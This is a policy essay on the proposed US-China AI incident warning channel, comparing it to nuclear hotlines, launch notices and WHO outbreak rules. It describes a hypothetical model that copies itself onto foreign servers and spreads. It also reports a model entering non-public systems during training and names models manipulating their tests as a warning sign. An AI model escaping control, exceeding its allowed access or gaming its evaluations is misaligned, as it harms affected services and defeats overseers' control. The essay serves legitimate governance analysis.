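On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. According to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, Chinese state media mentioned only talks on issues "relating to AI". Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next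 day that the talks had left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on September 25. The White House published its fact sheet that night, and China its own list of results the next day. In both, the governments promise a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and said that both leaders had agreed to the term. But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses "AI" throughout *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The difference in names is probably harmless. The lack of a public joint text is a bigger weakness, because such a text could help settle later disagreements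 about what the two governments had promised.

In a November 10 speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange would be valuable because China is outside the international testing network, but China's public summary did not mention it.

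Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week, around the Asia-Pacific summit of November 18 and 19. On November 20 Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent's remarks are the only source that news reports give for the agreement, and China's list of results from the September summit contains no such promise. Xi had made a broader and vaguer statement in Washington, that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

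| Subject | Written statements | Bessent's remarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish one | It is for prompt warnings about serious incidents |
| Dialogue | It will cover risks and benefits | It should also cover testing before release |
| Military decisions | Nothing about AI in China's September list | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved |

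Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The promise Bessent described would cover much more, but its public basis is a television interview. It also seems to cover only major military actions. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", which leaves open what counts as major.

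Even a written promise would be hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon programme in which AI organises and analyses battlefield information to speed up commanders' decisions. A commander with 30 seconds to approve the software's recommendation is involved in the decision but may have little control over it.

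### What a warning channel needs

To be useful, a warning channel needs both sides to agree on which events count as incidents and how serious they must be. They also need to agree on who answers calls at night, how soon the sender must call, and what each side should do next.

Two incidents in 2026 show why Bessent's word "serious" needs a definition. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training exercise, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. The July hack of Hugging Face involved a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents. It is unclear whether "serious" would cover a similar incident at a Chinese service. With a low threshold, officials would receive too many trivial reports, and with a very high one they might never use the channel.

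The contacts are also uncertain. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that for now the channel amounts to an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical staff. Both are senior economic officials who can get a president's attention, but they can't interpret technical evidence such as server logs. They also travel a lot and will eventually leave office.

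Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, wants designated contacts, emergency procedures and a scheme for classifying incidents. These would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche similarly warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

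As of November 17, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There is also no public deadline for sending a warning, though Bessent has talked of prompt warnings. The governments may have settled some of this privately, and they have good reason to keep contact details secret. But keeping the definition of an incident secret would be a problem, because AI companies have to know what to report.

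### Hotlines and launch notices

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The real hotline, which opened between Washington and Moscow in August 1963, was a pair of teleprinters that operators tested every hour. Written messages were less likely than a phone call to cause misunderstandings. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters had taken nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy in readable form.

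The hotline worked well in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet officers might have thought the United States was joining the war.

The hotline agreement did not oblige either country to send anything. A second agreement, in 1971, required each to notify the other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also had to give advance notice of missile launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. In 1988 they extended advance notice to every launch of a long-range land- or submarine-based ballistic missile. The notice had to arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, launch area and impact area.

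This kind of notice has outlasted much more ambitious arms control agreements. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would keep sending launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

A notice can still fail if it doesn't reach the right people. In 1995 Norway launched a scientific rocket that Russian radar crews thought might be an American missile. Norway had warned Russia weeks before, but nobody had told the crews. President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was already open when the rocket turned out to be harmless. A message from Bessent to He Lifeng could fail in the same way if He's office did not know which engineers needed it.

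The United States and China have less practice. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not get their Chinese counterparts to answer. China's defence minister also declined a call in 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. But in 2024 China gave Washington some advance notice of a missile test over the Pacific, though no bilateral agreement required it.

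*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the US and China need a habit of talking. Regular test messages would be an easy way to start one. The two militaries have also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. It isn't specifically about AI, but it might matter more than the Treasury's channel if an incident involved weapons.

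### The "no-surprise" treaty

Eric Schmidt's "no-surprise" treaty applies the idea behind launch notices to AI. The reason, Jaworek reports, is that a secret test "could be detected and trigger a reaction".

A government can give notice before a test much more easily than after an accident. Before a test, it knows what it plans to do, has time to write the message and admits no failure. It can send such notices every month until they become routine. After an accident, it may not know what happened, and has to admit a mistake while its experts are still arguing about the cause.

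The receiver also learns more from an unannounced missile test than from the absence of an accident report. If satellites see a missile that nobody announced, the receiver knows something is wrong, but a missing accident report may mean either that there was no accident or that the other side is hiding one.

Schmidt's reasoning depends on the test being visible. Early-warning satellites can detect a missile launch, so a state that keeps quiet about one gains little and may cause alarm. Most AI tests happen inside a data centre, where a rival probably can't see them, so a state can keep them secret with less risk. Advance notice of large training runs therefore needs ways to check computing power, which the two governments do not yet have.

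Negotiators would also have to decide what to announce. AI developers run so many tests that a notice for each would be useless. It would be better to announce only those in which agents with hacking skills can reach the open internet. The developer could give its government the dates and a way to recognise the agents' traffic, and the government could pass these on. Then, if the agents strayed onto a Chinese server, its owner could identify them quickly. However, an attacker might imitate the traffic to frame the developer.

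### If a model escaped

Suppose an American company discovers that a model has copied itself onto ten rented servers, some of them in China. The company doesn't know why, and the copies are searching for more machines.

The company's engineers first have to work out whether the model escaped or someone stole it, since the two could look alike for hours. Its lawyers will worry about lawsuits, and its executives about customers and regulators. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. An escape may not count as a critical safety incident until it hurts somebody, so the company could wait days to tell anyone without necessarily breaking the law.

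If the company instead calls Washington that afternoon, it might contact the NSA, the Commerce Department's testing centre or CISA. Whoever gets the call has to find someone with the authority to warn China. Officials will probably ask whether the warning reveals how capable the model is, or how American agencies trace it.

They will also notice the worse problem that, to help China remove the copies, the United States would have to say where they are. Chinese intelligence could then seize a frontier model that American export policy is meant to keep from China. Some officials will want to delete the copies remotely before calling. This might work, but if it didn't, China would discover an American model and American hackers on the same servers.

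Bessent then calls He, whose office has to reach the Chinese cloud company. If the number of copies doubles every six hours, the original ten become 160 after one day and 2,560 after two. These figures are invented, and a real model might run out of suitable machines much sooner, but they illustrate how far a model could spread during a day of legal review.

Washington could avoid some of the delay by splitting the warning in two. It would first tell China only that a model had escaped, that this was not an attack, and when the next message would come. This first message would reveal almost nothing about the model and might stop China from retaliating. The second message could give Chinese network operators ways to block copies of the model, once the two sides had agreed how to handle any they captured.

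If a Chinese company lost control of a model, the delays would probably come at different points. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give most network operators four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident to the authorities, so Beijing might hear sooner than Washington would about an incident at an American company. Chinese leaders might then take longer to tell anyone abroad. On September 8, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of stealing the output of American models to train their own. China denies this. A company facing that accusation would be reluctant to let American investigators examine its escaped model.

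### Missiles or outbreaks

Yang's main objection to the hotline comparison is that most AI risk is unlike the risk from nuclear arsenals. A few states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command, whereas AI models spread through companies and individual users. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February to a majority in September. If a user in Brazil modifies a Chinese model and loses control of it, other people will probably find out before Bessent or He does.

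Yang therefore thinks governments should treat AI risk more like a pathogen. The World Health Organization (WHO) already has rules for reporting outbreaks, and they are much more specific than anything made public about the AI channel.

| Question | AI channel, as far as public | Missile launches (1988) | Disease outbreaks (WHO rules) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts? | "Incidents" | Launches of long-range land- or submarine-based ballistic missiles | Events that may become international emergencies |
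| What is the threshold? | "Serious", according to Bessent | Every such launch | Usually, yes to two of four questions, such as whether the event is unusual |
| Who are the contacts? | Reportedly Bessent and He | Permanently staffed centres | A national office that others can always reach |
| What is the deadline? | None | At least 24 hours before | Within 24 hours of assessing the event |
| What follows? | Not stated | Usually nothing | The country keeps sharing information |

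The four-question test would adapt well to AI. Officials could ask whether a model's behaviour was dangerous, whether it was unexpected, whether it might cross a border and whether it could look like an attack. People with different politics might still give similar answers.

But governments have a poor record of reporting outbreaks when doing so embarrasses them. China was slow to disclose SARS in 2003. In December 2019 the WHO's China office learned of the first Covid cases from a notice on a Wuhan health authority's website, not from a formal report by Beijing. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so it may not want to copy the WHO's system openly.

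Yang's comparison suits accidents and models that anyone can download. The missile comparison is better for an incident that looks like a military attack, because the two governments need to reach each other within minutes and most other countries can't help.

### Brakes without trust

An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) calls for the two countries to agree on earlier warning signs and how they would respond to them. Wagman used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing.

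The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, sharp progress towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities, and unusual growth in computing power. Another could be developers adopting practices that make it harder to see what their systems are doing. If such signs showed danger outpacing safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause specified work.

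Wagman thinks this is possible without trust because neither government gains from losing control of a model. The two governments don't need to agree about censorship or surveillance. Verification doesn't have to be perfect either, as long as each side is likely enough to catch cheating, and can penalize it heavily enough, that complying is the better choice.

This is a sensible way to narrow the negotiations, but most of the signs are visible only inside a company. Outsiders can sometimes detect a surge in computing power, but they can't see how much research AI is doing or whether a model has started to manipulate its tests. Insiders may also disagree. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could say only that it was plausible the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold. If that finding required American companies to pause, the US government would want to know that someone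 with similar access was examining Chinese companies.

Politics is a more immediate obstacle. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Both positions are compatible with a channel that only carries messages, but not with enforceable limits on AI development.

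### Whether rivals would report their own failures

Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, considers the channel a confidence-building measure that both countries could easily adopt, but doubts that they would use it effectively. Harjani also points out that the channel has no role for companies, which would usually know about an incident first.

The history of nuclear accidents supports the doubt. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring early notice of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union signed it after learning that other countries could detect its accidents without being told.

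AI incidents leave traces, as OpenAI learned from Transluce's findings, though these are less reliable than radioactive fallout. A government that expects an incident to be exposed has a reason to disclose it first, but it will be tempted to wait if it expects to fix the problem quietly.

The channel might therefore be more useful for asking questions. If strange software attacked a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have little reason to hide this from Washington and could ask whether the software was American. Washington could admit an accident and explain how to block the software, or deny responsibility and risk exposure later. Even "we don't know yet" would be a useful answer if Washington also set a time for the next call.

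A right to ask about incidents also has precedents. The 1971 agreement let either superpower request information about an unexplained nuclear incident, and the WHO can ask a government about a rumoured outbreak and expect a first reply within 24 hours. Bessent and He could add a similar right before agreeing on a definition of an incident, because the country asking would decide which events to ask about.
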